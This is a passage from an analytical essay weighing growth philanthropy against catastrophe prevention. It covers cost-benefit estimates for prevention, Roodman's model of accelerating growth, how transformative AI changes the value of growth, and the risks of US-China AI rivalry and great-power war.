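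The same reply raises the possibility that even a constant risk could be much lower than 0.1% a year. If 0.1% and 0.01% are equally likely, the future lasts about 5,500 years on average, the same as with a constant risk of about 0.018% a year.

These answers depend on guesses about how safe the world will be centuries from now, and a small change in a guess can change the result tenfold. Thorstad (2024), in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, also argues that three common errors lead people to overestimate the value of reducing risk. His work is a good reason not to rely on figures like Bostrom's 10 million years, but a weaker reason to prefer growth, because a high and lasting risk also shortens how long anyone can enjoy a level gain.

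### Prevention without the far future

Many people do not think it would be a great loss if future generations never existed. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should spend far more on prevention even if this view is right. They use ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the method American agencies already apply to road safety and pollution.

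They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. Using Ord's estimates for the next hundred years, they combine a 10% risk from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from full-scale nuclear war, for a total of about 17%. Spread evenly, this is 1.85% per decade. The average American would have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, around ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

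Shulman and Thornley propose a package of measures that they expect to cost less than $400 billion over a decade. It includes prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, a network to detect new pathogens in waste water, nuclear diplomacy and research on AI safety. They assume that it would lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, and calculate the benefit to Americans as follows:

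1. A catastrophe would kill at least five people in every nine, so the package lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, it saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million a life, the lowest value that the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the benefit comes only after ten years, discounting it at 7% a year reduces it to $646 billion.

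About $517 billion of this goes to Americans who are already alive, so the package is worth its cost even if we count only them. Shulman and Thornley think a cut of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic, which would make the benefits more than five times the cost. With the department's main figure of $11.8 million a life and a discount rate of 3%, the benefits would be more than 20 times the cost.

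The weakest step is the assumed reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley support it by asking readers to imagine thousands of worlds like ours and judge whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every thousand. To do that, the package would have to remove about a twentieth of the decade's risk, which seems plausible but is hard to check. About 94% of the costs they itemise are for pandemics, with up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance, so we can't infer much from the total about whether work on AI is worth its cost.

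But by the same method, work on AI would be worthwhile even if it reduced risk only slightly. Spending $10 billion would be justified if it lowered the risk of a global catastrophe over the decade by about one in 65,000. A donor spending $100 million would need to lower that risk by about one in 6.5 million.

Meeting this standard does not show that safety work is better than growth work, because some growth work may exceed it by more. Pritchett's pessimistic estimate put the benefits of an Indian research institute at 100 times its cost, though that estimate also relied on guessed probabilities. Someone who cares only about people alive today would have to compare particular projects, as Bostrom said of the person-affecting view.

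Shulman and Thornley do not want governments to go much further than cost-benefit analysis recommends. A government that treated the loss of future generations as overwhelmingly important might cut pensions and medical care to build underground colonies, or hold back useful technologies because of tiny risks. Voters would not accept this. Going this far might also add little safety, because the best measures are already worth their cost to people alive today, and additional measures tend to overlap with them.

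To illustrate the overlap, they imagine a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen spreads and a 10% chance that, if it does, it ends civilisation, for a total risk of 1%. Halving either chance removes half a percentage point of risk. Halving the other as well removes only another quarter of a point.

They make an exception for shelters where a small group could survive and rebuild. These shelters would do little for most people alive today, but some people would pay for them out of concern for the future. If Americans were willing to contribute an average of $5 a year, the government could justifiably spend $1.65 billion a year on them.

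The two ways of counting differ most over nuclear war. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at about 5%, but the chance that nuclear war causes an existential catastrophe this century at 0.1%. Someone who counts only existential catastrophes would therefore give priority to AI and pandemics, unless they thought a nuclear war would make a later catastrophe much more likely. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today has a much stronger reason to spend money on preventing nuclear war, because it could kill billions of them even if humanity recovered.

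## The argument that a rapid AI revolution makes growth work now matter less

Someone who cares only about the next century or two may not be persuaded by Bostrom's appeal to a billion-year future, but may still have a reason to put growth work second. If AI soon makes economies grow ten times as fast as they do now, the world would have reached any extra output a donor can bring about today a few months later anyway.

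The full argument starts from the idea that growth will accelerate over the coming decades until it meets physical limits, such as the supply of energy or the speed of light. A society that grew slightly faster in the 2020s would reach those limits slightly sooner. After that it would be exactly as rich as it would have been without the extra growth, and it might stay on this plateau for far longer than it took to get there. Growth work would then be only a speed-up. (An earlier start would also let people settle a little more of space before the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach, but that effect seems very small.)

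### Ten thousand years of acceleration

The expectation that growth will accelerate comes partly from history. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), a study for Open Philanthropy, uses estimates of the world's yearly output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. They rise from about $1.6 billion, or four million people living on $400 a year each, to $74 trillion. The early doublings of output probably took thousands of years and the latest took 19, whereas at a constant growth rate every doubling would take the same time.

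The standard model of growth, which won Robert Solow a Nobel prize, assumes that technology improves at a fixed rate however rich a society is. Roodman instead lets the economy invest in technology as it invests in factories and skills. He uses a small example to show why growth then speeds up:

1. An economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output a year.
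2. Over a generation it invests enough to double all four. Twice the labour, capital and skills would double output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4.
3. With four times the output, the next generation can invest four times as much. Each input rises by 4 units instead of 1, from 2 to 6, and output grows ninefold, to 36.

If technology had stayed the same, output would have doubled in the first generation and again in the second, which is ordinary steady growth.

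Roodman also fitted a simpler model to the historical data. In it, growth depends only on the size of the economy and on random shocks such as the Black Death. His estimate of the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047, give or take 16 years. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, by a colleague of his, restates the forecast as a finite growth rate. Under the model, there is a 50% chance that world output will be growing by at least 30% a year by 2043.

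Roodman does not expect infinite output, because the time new techniques take to spread is enough to rule it out. When his model includes natural resources that growth uses up, the explosion in output turns into a collapse. He treats the result as a sign that the world economy is unstable, and he thinks AI is the most plausible cause of another great acceleration.

There are good reasons not to rely on the date. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues extended the trend in world population in much the same way and found that it would become infinite on 13 November 2026. Population growth instead peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020. Roodman's model also fits recent decades badly. The smooth curve through his data implies that world output was growing by about 6% a year in 2019, but output grew by an average of only 3.7% a year between 2000 and 2019.

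*Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* offers an explanation for the slowdown that allows for a later acceleration. If ideas get harder to find, growth needs ever more people looking for them. For most of history, more output meant more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. That feedback loop ended when richer families began to have fewer children. AI could restore it if extra output paid for more computers that did research.

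### Whether the argument needs acceleration

This history may not matter, because even steady growth has to end at some point. Vinding's *The future of growth* estimates that if energy use kept growing by 2.3% a year, we would need more power than the sun produces in about 1,400 years. Compared with a plateau of a billion years, 1,400 years of growth is almost as brief as 40. Someone who already accepts Bostrom's case for survival therefore learns nothing new from Roodman's model.

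Whether AI speeds up growth matters much more to someone who plans for a shorter future, as Cowen does. At the present growth rate, a lead gained today could last for most of the 700 or 800 years that he expects civilisation to have left, but it would last less than 50 years if AI takes the economy to its limits by the 2070s. The argument therefore most weakens cases for growth like his, which otherwise withstand the appeal to the far future.

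### What a 5% lead is worth

Suppose that reforms raise growth from 2% to 2.5% a year for ten years, from 2026 to 2036, after which growth returns to whatever it would have been. Output is then about 5% higher than without the reforms, since (1.025/1.02)^10 is about 1.05. If growth from then on is g, the time it would have taken to gain that 5% anyway is

time gained = ln(1.05)/ln(1 + g).

The last column of the table caps output at a thousand times its 2036 level. The number is arbitrary, but some cap is needed to show how long the lead can last.

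| Growth after 2036 | Progress that the 5% lead is worth | Years until output reaches the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.5 years | 349 |
| 4% | 15 months | 176 |
| 20% | 3 months | 38 |
| 30% | 2 months | 26 |

The lead is 5% of output in every row, but fast growth shortens the time people benefit from it, and the plateau arrives three months early instead of two and a half years early. With a 700-year future and the break-even from the case for survival, a 2.5-year lead is worth as much as a rise of about 0.35 percentage points in the chance of survival, while a three-month lead is worth about 0.04 points.

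If growth keeps accelerating instead of settling at 20%, the lead can briefly become very large. On Roodman's curve, a 5% lead in 2036 brings the explosion forward by three to four months. Half a year before the explosion would otherwise have happened, output would be about five times as high as without the lead. But the gap closes within months, when the slower path reaches the same limits.

This argument counts heavily against growth work only if three conditions hold, and each is open to serious doubt. AI has to arrive soon, because a 5% lead keeps its full value for as long as growth stays at 2%. The growth AI brings must not depend on policies that donors could change today. That growth also has to reach the people growth work would have helped.

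### Gains before AI arrives, and for people it may not reach

People benefit from the reforms well before the ten years are over. By 2036 their extra income adds up to a little over a quarter of one year's income. For a family near subsistence, that money could keep a child alive or in school. If it came too late, later abundance would not undo the harm.

After AI arrives, the value of the lead depends on how quickly the benefit of extra money falls as people get richer. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to wellbeing, a 5% lead is worth as much each year in a rich world as in a poor one. Suppose instead that each doubling adds half as much as the one before. After 20 years of 20% growth, income is 38 times higher and a 5% lead is worth a 38th of what it was at the start, compared with two-thirds after 20 years of 2% growth.

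On the second view, a donor who expects a rapid AI revolution should prefer help that arrives early. A malaria net protects a child within months, while New York's zoning reform is expected to add new homes over 15 years. If AI transforms the economy within ten years, much of the benefit of those homes will come after people are already far richer.

This argument assumes that AI's gains will reach poor countries, which is far from certain. Rethink Priorities' *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026) finds the most promise in medicine and farming. Neglected tropical diseases cause about 12% of the world's disease burden but receive less than 1% of research spending, and AI could shorten the search for vaccines and treatments. Better weather forecasts could also help farmers, since text-message forecasts have already raised yields by up to 66% in parts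 of sub-Saharan Africa.

But such gains may not make poor countries much richer. M-Pesa, a mobile payment service that spread through East Africa, reduced poverty and helped families cope with bad years, but there is much weaker evidence that it raised productivity across the economy. New diagnostic tools still need trained staff and working supply chains. Rethink Priorities also worries that AI will help authoritarian governments watch their citizens more cheaply, and that rulers who no longer depend on their people's labour will have less reason to invest in their education.

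Poor countries have most reliably grown rich by making goods for export with cheap labour, and the larger fear is that automation in rich countries could remove that advantage. The Argument's *We may miss the sweatshops* warns that if this happens, poor countries would lose their main route out of poverty just as rich countries lost their economic reason to admit immigrants. There is little precedent for rich countries making transfers large and lasting enough to replace export manufacturing.

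*AI and the Future of Development* describes a more hopeful possibility, in which cheap teaching, health care and energy let people in poor countries live much better without a matching rise in GDP. The essay predicts that this will happen at the same time as the loss of factory jobs.

If AI's gains bypass poor countries, those countries stay in the top rows of the table, and a 5% lead there could still be worth years of progress. This is a strong reply in defence of growth work, but it does not apply to every project. Hillebrandt and Halstead based their case for growth advocacy on episodes such as China's, which relied heavily on exports. If the export route to growth is closing, advice on how to follow it will be worth less than it was in 1980, unless a country can industrialize before it closes.

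### Policies that AI growth may depend on

The Abundance and Growth Fund, the $120 million fund that Berger and Reid announced, has a different reply. Its statement of guiding ideas, *28 Thoughts on Abundance and Growth*, argues that faster invention makes it more valuable to remove the permits and approval processes that slow the adoption of new technology. An AI system might design a hundred promising drugs in a week, but patients won't get them until somebody has run the trials.

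A central idea of *A.I. and Our Economic Future* is that progress is only as fast as its slowest necessary step. Each of us has access to about 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, yet we are not 100 million times more productive, because computers have sped up only some of the things we do. The Economic Innovation Group, an American think tank, expects in *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* that ideas from AI researchers will face barriers to implementation just as human ideas do. According to *Heretical Thoughts on AI by Eli Dourado*, a commentary on Dourado's essay, his main point is that some of the largest sectors face legal and social obstacles that better technology alone will not remove.

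A reform that removes such an obstacle could be worth far more than the one in the worked example. Suppose AI would raise growth from 2% to 20% once a country adopted it widely, and better rules let this happen one year earlier. By the end of that year, output would be about 18% higher than without the reform (1.20/1.02 ≈ 1.18). That lead is more than three times as large as the one from ten years of slightly faster growth. At 20% growth, it equals about 11 months of progress, compared with three for the smaller lead.

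Still, governments might change these rules without a donor's help. When growth is 2%, a country that blocks new housing loses a little each year, and few voters notice. But if a technology were producing 20% growth elsewhere, a country that kept it out would fall behind its neighbours within a few years, and voters and companies would demand change. If so, the donor's money would only make the reform happen sooner.

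The history of electricity suggests that this pressure can be weak in countries that lack several things at once. Electric power has been useful for about 140 years, yet around 600 million Africans still do not have it. Where a country lacks reliable power, good internet connections and trained technicians, an investor who supplies one of them gains little until others supply the rest. A donor may therefore add most where the profits from AI alone would not attract investment.

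Coefficient Giving lists housing, energy, innovation policy, clinical trials and government capacity among the fund's areas of work, and the reply does not support them all equally. Energy and clinical trials look like bottlenecks that could hold back AI's benefits. The case for housing is less clear, since the usual economic argument for more homes in productive cities assumes that it matters where people work. Technion's 2026 notice of a Coefficient Giving funding call mentions building poor countries' capacity to test and regulate medicines before AI-enabled treatments overwhelm their existing systems.

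Faster adoption is also not always safer. Building power plants for data centres could bring forward dangerous AI systems along with useful ones, while better clinical trials mostly help people use discoveries AI has already made.

### Whether early wealth buys a lasting share

The plateau argument treats the world as a single economy, so it leaves out who owns what when the plateau arrives. If ownership at the transition determines how people share the later gains, faster growth now could permanently improve the position of particular families or countries, even if its effect on world output soon disappears.

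Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, builds a model of this. On the day transformative AI arrives, it takes over all human labour, and each household receives a share of the AI labour that depends on its wealth:

share of household i = (k_i/K)^λ, divided by the average of this quantity over all households,

where k_i is the household's capital, K is the average household's capital and λ measures how strongly wealth counts. With λ = 0, everyone gets the same. With λ = 1, a household that is 5% richer than another gets 5% more AI labour. With λ = 4, it gets about 22% more, since 1.05^4 is about 1.22.

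Households that expect this have a strong reason to save, and they will lend only if the interest makes up for the future share they give up. With λ = 1 and forecasts of AI's arrival from when Maresca wrote, this raises one-year interest rates to 10–16%, compared with about 3% when wealth does not affect the shares. But everyone is saving for the same reason, so no one gets ahead and all consume less in the meantime. Maresca compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's sensible choice leaves everybody worse off.

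The model concerns households, but the same could plausibly apply to countries. That would be a reason to help poor countries and poor families acquire wealth before AI arrives. It is a much weaker reason to pursue growth in general, because a reform that makes everyone 5% richer changes nobody's share of wealth. A family can gain share only if others lose it, so for a donor who cares about everyone equally, the benefit comes from making shares more equal.

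Maresca assumes the link between wealth and later shares, and leaves open whether markets or politics would produce it. He also holds the total amount of AI labour fixed. If people could keep building AI systems as they now build machines, those who started with little might catch up. A government could also bring λ close to zero by giving every household an equal claim on AI labour. A donor who worries about permanent inequality might therefore do more good by working on such laws than by trying to raise growth beforehand.

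### Weighing fast, slow and no transformation

AI may also change the economy slowly. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey 2026) cites work by the economists Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which AI raises output by about 4% by 2040 and any explosion in growth becomes visible only after 2100. In that case, the reforms in the worked example would raise output by 2040 more than AI would.

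A donor can take all the forecasts into account by giving each scenario a probability, working out what a project achieves in each, and averaging the results, weighted by probability. Suppose that growth from 2036 is 20% in a fast scenario, 4% in a slow one and 2% if AI transforms nothing, with the same thousandfold ceiling as before. Suppose also that a 5% gain in income is equally valuable at any level of wealth.

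The ordinary reform builds up its 5% lead over ten years, which is worth about five years at the full 5%, and then keeps the lead until the economy reaches the ceiling. This gives about 43 years of 5% higher income in the fast scenario, 181 in the slow one and 354 without a transformation. A reform that brings the faster growth forward by one year is worth about 126 such years in the fast scenario, 70 in the slow one and none without a transformation.

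| Probability of fast / slow / no transformation | Ordinary reform: average years of 5% higher income | Adopting AI a year earlier: the same measure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% / 40% / 50% | 254 | 41 |
| 40% / 40% / 20% | 160 | 78 |
| 80% / 15% / 5% | 79 | 111 |

Even a donor who is 80% confident of fast AI should value the ordinary reform at more than a fifth of what it would be worth if AI changed nothing. More than half of that value comes from the two scenarios the donor thinks unlikely. If the ceiling on output were a million times today's level, the figures would roughly double but the proportions would hardly change. Fast AI therefore makes ordinary growth work negligible only for a donor who is nearly certain it will happen, or who cares about the very distant future, a concern that would favour survival anyway.

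The table also suggests that a donor's view of AI should affect which growth projects they choose. The ordinary reform is about twice as good at even odds, while the adoption reform is better for someone who strongly expects fast AI. This comparison assumes that the two reforms cost the same, and nobody has shown that a donor could bring AI adoption forward by a year or add half a percentage point to growth for a decade.

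At least one large funder has begun to hedge against rapid AI progress. Coefficient Giving had a call for proposals open in mid-2026, titled *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI*. In it, the foundation says that AI progress could be transformative in the coming years, but that the vast majority of its work on health, science and growth does not focus on that possibility. Deena Mousa, the programme officer who introduces the call, writes that global health philanthropy has historically assumed the future would be fairly continuous with the past.

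The foundation expected to spend $10–30 million through the call, according to Arizona State University's 2026 notice of it. One suggested topic is how transformative AI should change estimates of cost-effectiveness. The sum is between a twelfth and a quarter of what the foundation committed to its Abundance and Growth Fund, so the call looks more like an effort to find out how much AI should change the foundation's plans than a decision to give up on ordinary growth.

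The probabilities matter even more when the alternative is work on AI safety. Suppose a safety project is useful only if AI is fast. When the chance of fast AI rises from 40% to 80%, as in the last two rows of the table, the project's value doubles and the ordinary reform's value halves. A donor who had thought the two equally good would now think the safety project about four times as good.

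## The case for focusing on AI rivalry between great powers

A donor who expects AI to transform the economy soon has a reason to prefer safety work to ordinary growth work, but safety work includes very different projects. The money could go to technical research on controlling AI systems, to defences against engineered diseases, or to easing the rivalry between the United States and China. The case for working on the rivalry has four premises:

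1. The arrival of very capable AI may settle how the long-run future goes, because people could lose control of it, or because whoever controls it could make their own power and values permanent.
2. Rivalry between great powers affects how carefully they develop and use AI.
3. The same rivalry makes war more likely, and a war would also undo much of what growth work achieves.
4. Few people work where AI and great-power politics meet, so one more person or grant could make an unusually large difference.

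Many AI researchers take the first premise seriously. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, who gave a 50% chance that AI could outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. In the same survey, 40% thought power-seeking AI was at least as likely as not to emerge by 2043. An AI that seeks power might not get it, so this result is not a forecast of catastrophe.

On the second premise, the same paper quotes a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept a 10% or higher risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind a rival. Some people draw the opposite conclusion, that the United States should build a large lead, which it could use to work on safety.

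### Three routes from rivalry to catastrophe

Rendall and colleagues divide the dangers of an AI race into being overtaken, war and loss of control. In *Great power conflict*, an 80,000 Hours guide for people choosing a career, the researcher Stephen Clare describes three ways conflict between great powers in general could damage the long-run future. Tension could make other dangers worse, a war could destroy civilisation, or a war could change which countries and values shape what comes after.

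Tension can do harm without fighting. During the Cold War, the world's nuclear warheads increased from about 300 in 1950 to over 64,000 in 1986. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 but went on developing them for decades, and accidental releases from its laboratories killed dozens of people. Tension also made ordinary mistakes dangerous. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace because its pilot made a navigation error near the North Pole. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and American fighters carrying nuclear weapons took off to protect it.

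Hostile governments also find it harder to cooperate on other problems. In 2022 China broke off climate talks with the United States over American actions in Taiwan. *Risks from great power conflicts* (Tse, 2018) compares great-power conflict to smoking, which can kill in many ways. Quitting smoking lowers the risk of several diseases at once, and easing tension between great powers might likewise make AI, biological weapons and nuclear weapons less dangerous.

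War could also cause a catastrophe directly, if the countries fighting used nuclear or biological weapons on a very large scale. Even if many people survived, they might lack the power stations, trade and skills to keep modern life going. Clare guesses that they would eventually rebuild, but they would be more vulnerable to other disasters in the meantime.

A smaller war could still change the course of history. Before the Second World War most of the world was autocratic, and fascists ruled several of the most powerful countries. The Allied victory led to new international institutions and a wave of democratisation. A dictatorship that won the next such war might use digital surveillance to keep power for much longer than earlier dictatorships could. Who wins matters most if AI soon makes the existing distribution of power permanent, because the victors might then never lose power.

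Rendall and colleagues treat being overtaken as a separate danger, though it affects the long-run future in a similar way. It is a serious loss for the country that falls behind, but a donor who cares about everyone equally has to ask whether the winner would govern worse than the loser would have, and for how long.

### How likely a great-power war is

Over the past 500 years the world has had about two great-power wars a century. If the risk stayed at that level, 2% a year, the chance of at least one more between 2023 and 2100 would be about 80%. But there has been no such war for about 80 years, and scholars disagree about what this shows.

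The psychologist Steven Pinker is the best-known defender of the view that war has declined. Several factors might explain such a decline. Nuclear weapons would make a great-power war enormously destructive. Democracies have almost never fought each other, and the share of countries that are democracies has grown from under 10% in 1945 to about half. World exports grew almost thirtyfold between 1950 and 2014, so a war would now disrupt far more trade. International bodies such as the United Nations also give governments a place to settle disputes.

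Bear Braumoeller, a political scientist who wrote *Only the Dead* (2019), thinks the long peace could be luck. If the risk of a great-power war were a constant 2% a year, there would still be about a 20% chance of going 80 years without one. Several close calls during the Cold War could easily have ended the peace.

Clare (2022) replies in *How likely is World War III?* that there is some evidence of a lasting change in the risk of war. He argues that the long peace would be somewhat surprising if the risk were constant, and he thinks there are fairly strong reasons to believe that nuclear weapons have made war more destructive and trade has made peace more profitable.

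A simple calculation shows how far the evidence should move someone who starts out undecided. Suppose the yearly risk is either still 2% or has fallen to 0.5%, an illustrative figure, and that each seemed equally likely in 1945. Eighty years of peace had a 20% chance of happening in the first case and a 67% chance in the second. The chance that the risk is still 2% is now

0.20/(0.20 + 0.67) ≈ 23%.

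The chance of a war by 2100 is about 78% if the risk is still 2% a year and 31% if it has fallen. Weighting the two cases by how likely each is gives about 42%. The long peace is therefore a good reason to think war has become less likely, but the remaining risk is still high enough to worry about.

In his own estimate, Clare also adjusts the historical rate for the possibility that war has become rarer. He finds a 45% chance of a great-power war between 2023 and 2100, or about 0.8% a year. If the risk were the same every year, the chance of a war before 2050 would be 22%. In his guide for 80,000 Hours, he puts that chance higher, at about one in three, after also considering forecasts and current relations between the powers.

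Some of these numbers include wars much smaller than a world war. The one-in-three estimate counts any conflict between two or more of the United States, China, Russia and India that causes at least 1,000 battle deaths in a year, so a border war in the Himalayas could qualify. The historical rate of two a century counts much larger wars, those involving at least two-thirds of the great powers of their time. *Can a war cause human extinction?*, a later essay on Clare's work, quotes his estimate of about a 10% chance this century of a war at least as bad as the Second World War.

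Forecasters on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, gave the following probabilities in March and June 2023. These probabilities may have changed considerably since then.

| Event | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| War between the United States and China | before 2035 | 17% |
| War between China and India | before 2035 | 19% |
| War between the United States and Russia | before 2050 | 20% |
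| At least 100 deaths in a conflict between China and Taiwan | by 2050 | 68% |
| A world war that kills more than 10 million people | before 2050 | 20% |
| Use of a nuclear weapon in war | by 2050 | 31% |

A survey of 50 experts by the Project for the Study of the 21st Century gave a lower figure for the United States and China, a median of 10% over 20 years. Clare gives the survey less weight because the organisers did not say who the experts were or how accurate their past predictions had been.

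These estimates don't measure how much of the risk of war comes from AI. China and the United States were at odds over Taiwan long before either worried about superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). If AI rivalry accounts for a quarter of a 20% risk of war, eliminating that rivalry would lower the risk by five percentage points. A donor who wants to prevent war for its own sake might do better to fund work on the Taiwan dispute directly.

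### How bad it could be

Most wars are small, and a few are enormous. One widely used dataset contains 95 wars between states since 1816. The median war killed 8,000 people in battle, but the average is 334,000, because the Second World War alone accounts for more than half of the battle deaths. Including civilians, that war killed about 66 million people, or 3% of everyone alive. Genghis Khan's conquests probably killed about 9.5% of the world's population, though they took two decades.

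This pattern resembles a power law, in which every tenfold increase in a war's size makes it rarer by the same factor. *How bad could a war get?* (Clare and Martin, 2022) explains how Clare used a power law to estimate the risk of extinction. He assumed that a war with at least 1,000 battle deaths would continue to break out about every two years, and he took the shape of the power law from Braumoeller. From this he calculated a chance of about 1% that a war before 2100 would kill eight billion people.

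In the version of this calculation that 80,000 Hours gives, any one war has at least a one-in-3,300 chance of killing everybody. A simple formula that fits this figure is

chance that a war kills at least x people in battle = (x/1,000)^(−0.51).

Each tenfold increase in deaths then makes a war about three times rarer. About one war in 144 would be as deadly as the Second World War, which is consistent with one such war among 95. Over a century with 50 wars, the chance of extinction would be 1.5%.

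However, this estimate depends on wars far larger than any in the data. With an exponent of 0.7 instead of 0.51, the chance of extinction over the century falls to about 0.07%, a twentieth of the first figure. We would then expect only about 0.1 wars the size of the Second World War among the 95 wars, but the fact that one occurred is too little evidence to rule out an exponent of 0.7.

Clare also thinks 1.5% is too high, because governments would have strong reasons to stop fighting long before everyone was dead, and a conventional war on that scale would be almost impossible to organise. But the data leave out civilian deaths and include wars fought with cannon and horses, so they may understate what modern weapons can do. When he instead adds up guesses of the risk from nuclear weapons, biological weapons, AI, unknown future weapons and conventional war, he gets about 0.025%, or one in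 4,000. His final estimate for this century is a 0.025% to 1% chance of an extinction-level war, and a 0.05% to 2% chance of any war that directly does serious damage to the long-run future.

Estimates of the risk from nuclear weapons vary just as much. Tse reports that academics at a conference in Oxford put the chance of extinction through nuclear war this century at 1%. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at 0.1%, and 80,000 Hours puts it at 0.01%.

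Part of the disagreement concerns nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and ruins harvests around the world. Luisa Rodriguez, who has studied nuclear risk, put the chance that a nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia would cause a severe nuclear winter at about 11%. That figure assumes the main climate studies are right. Clare would lower it to perhaps 5% because other scientists dispute those studies. Such a winter could starve billions of people without causing human extinction.

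### What a war would do to growth

Another part of the third premise is that a great-power war would undo what growth work achieves. Rebuilding after the Second World War cost trillions of today's dollars, and 80,000 Hours thinks rebuilding after a much larger war could cost tens of trillions. At $30 trillion, a donor's $100 million would pay for itself in avoided rebuilding costs if it lowered the chance of such a war by one in 300,000.

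Growth work sets a higher standard than that. Pritchett's pessimistic estimate put the benefits of an Indian research institute at 100 times its cost. To match that ratio by saving rebuilding costs alone, the donor would have to lower the chance of the war by about one in 3,000. $100 million may not be enough to do that, since governments already spend heavily on avoiding war.

The deaths from a war matter more than the cost of rebuilding. A war that killed 3% of the world's present population would kill about 240 million people. Lowering its probability by one in 3,000 would save 80,000 lives on average, at a cost of $1,250 each. So a donor could reasonably choose this work for the sake of people alive today, if they could find a project that lowers the risk by roughly that much.

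The economic damage might also be temporary. World output has grown more than tenfold since the Second World War. If a war reduced output by 10% and growth then returned to 2% a year, output would be about five years behind where it would have been without the war. A war that the world recovers from is therefore much like a delay in growth. By the reasoning in the case for survival, a delay matters far less over the long run than a small change in the chance of extinction.

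### How AI could make war more likely

Automated warfare leaves less time to think, so a government may fear losing its nuclear weapons before a human can decide to use them. It might then let software decide whether to launch. The Soviet "dead hand" system already automated part of the decision to retaliate. Several nuclear powers have since promised to keep humans in charge, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that all of them would keep that promise. Automation might appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground.

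Software might sometimes decide more calmly than a frightened general, but it can miss things that people grasp easily, and an enemy can trick it. The strategist Kenneth Payne, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that AI built to treat its opponents as perfectly rational might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided.

There is some doubt about how much accidents matter. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Karl Mueller of the research organisation RAND says he thinks there is strong historical evidence that wars do not start by accident. Clare agrees that most wars have been deliberate, but points out that nuclear weapons leave much less time to clear up a mistake. Even if Mueller is right, having less time to decide could make leaders more likely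 to choose war based on bad information.

AI could also make it harder to know which country is stronger, since governments cannot count a rival's software as they count missiles, and tests of AI systems are often inaccurate. A country might enter a crisis without knowing that hackers had broken into its weapons.

Suppose two states are in a dispute over something worth 100, and war would cost each of them 10. If each thinks it has a 55% chance of winning, each expects to gain 45 from a war, so an equal split, which gives each 50, is better for both. But if each thinks its chance is 70%, each expects to gain 60. No division of 100 can give them both 60, so neither will accept a deal that the other would offer.

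Uncertainty can also make states more cautious. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford University, argues in another chapter of the collection that a government worried about hidden cyberattacks will be less confident that any complicated operation will work. If both sides have this doubt, war could become slightly less likely.

Third, AI could weaken nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side being able to retaliate after an attack. A state with much better AI might be able to find its rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a defence that stops nearly every missile. Even if it could do neither, a rival that feared losing its deterrent might be quicker to use its nuclear weapons in a crisis.

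### Why a state might attack before it falls behind

In Mueller's usage, a preventive attack uses force or related methods, such as cyberattacks, to weaken a rival before an expected or possible conflict. Targets could include data centres, chip factories, power stations, AI models or the people who build the models.

A country might do this even if it would rather live in peace. Fearon set out the logic in an influential 1995 article on why rational states fight. Suppose again that two states, A and B, are disputing something worth 100 and would each suffer losses of 10 in a war. A has a 50% chance of winning today, but expects this to fall to 20% once B has better AI.

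If A fights now, it can expect

0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40.

If A waits, B could expect 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70 from a later war and will refuse any deal that gives it less. A can then get at most 30, so it is better off fighting now.

This is wasteful, because a war destroys 20 in total and both states would prefer a lasting deal that gave A anything between 40 and 60. B could offer such a deal today, but A has no reason to trust B, which could demand more as soon as it became stronger. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Clare thinks one is central to relations between the United States and China, because China's economy has been growing faster.

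In general, A prefers to attack now if

(p₁ − p₂) × V > c_A + c_B,

where p₁ is its chance of winning now, p₂ its chance of winning later, V the value of what the states are fighting over, and c_A and c_B what a war costs each of them. In the example the left side is 30 and the right side 20.

Under the formula, the war could be avoided in several ways. B could compensate A in advance with something worth at least 10 that B cannot take back. A slower or smaller shift in power would also help, since a fall from 50% to 35% would reduce the left side of the formula to 15. A also has less reason to attack if it doubts that the shift will happen. Without a shift, A could get as much as 60 from a later deal. Assuming A always expects the best deal available, it attacks only if it thinks the shift is more than two-thirds likely.

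Nuclear weapons change the numbers most. If each country would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war, ten times the value of what they are fighting over, the right-hand side becomes 2,000 and an open attack makes no sense. This fits Rendall and colleagues' doubts about preventive war between nuclear-armed rivals. But they also point out that the United States was willing to risk nuclear war in 1962 rather than accept Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a rival's superintelligence might look worse than those missiles did.

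Sabotage is more tempting than open war because it takes few resources and victims may not know who did it. Suppose A loses only 2 by carrying it out and it always prevents the shift, so that A can still get 60 from a later deal instead of 30. If A would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war, sabotage is worthwhile for A as long as the chance that it leads to nuclear war is below about 3%. One government may accept a risk this small in one crisis, but several governments could take such risks many times.

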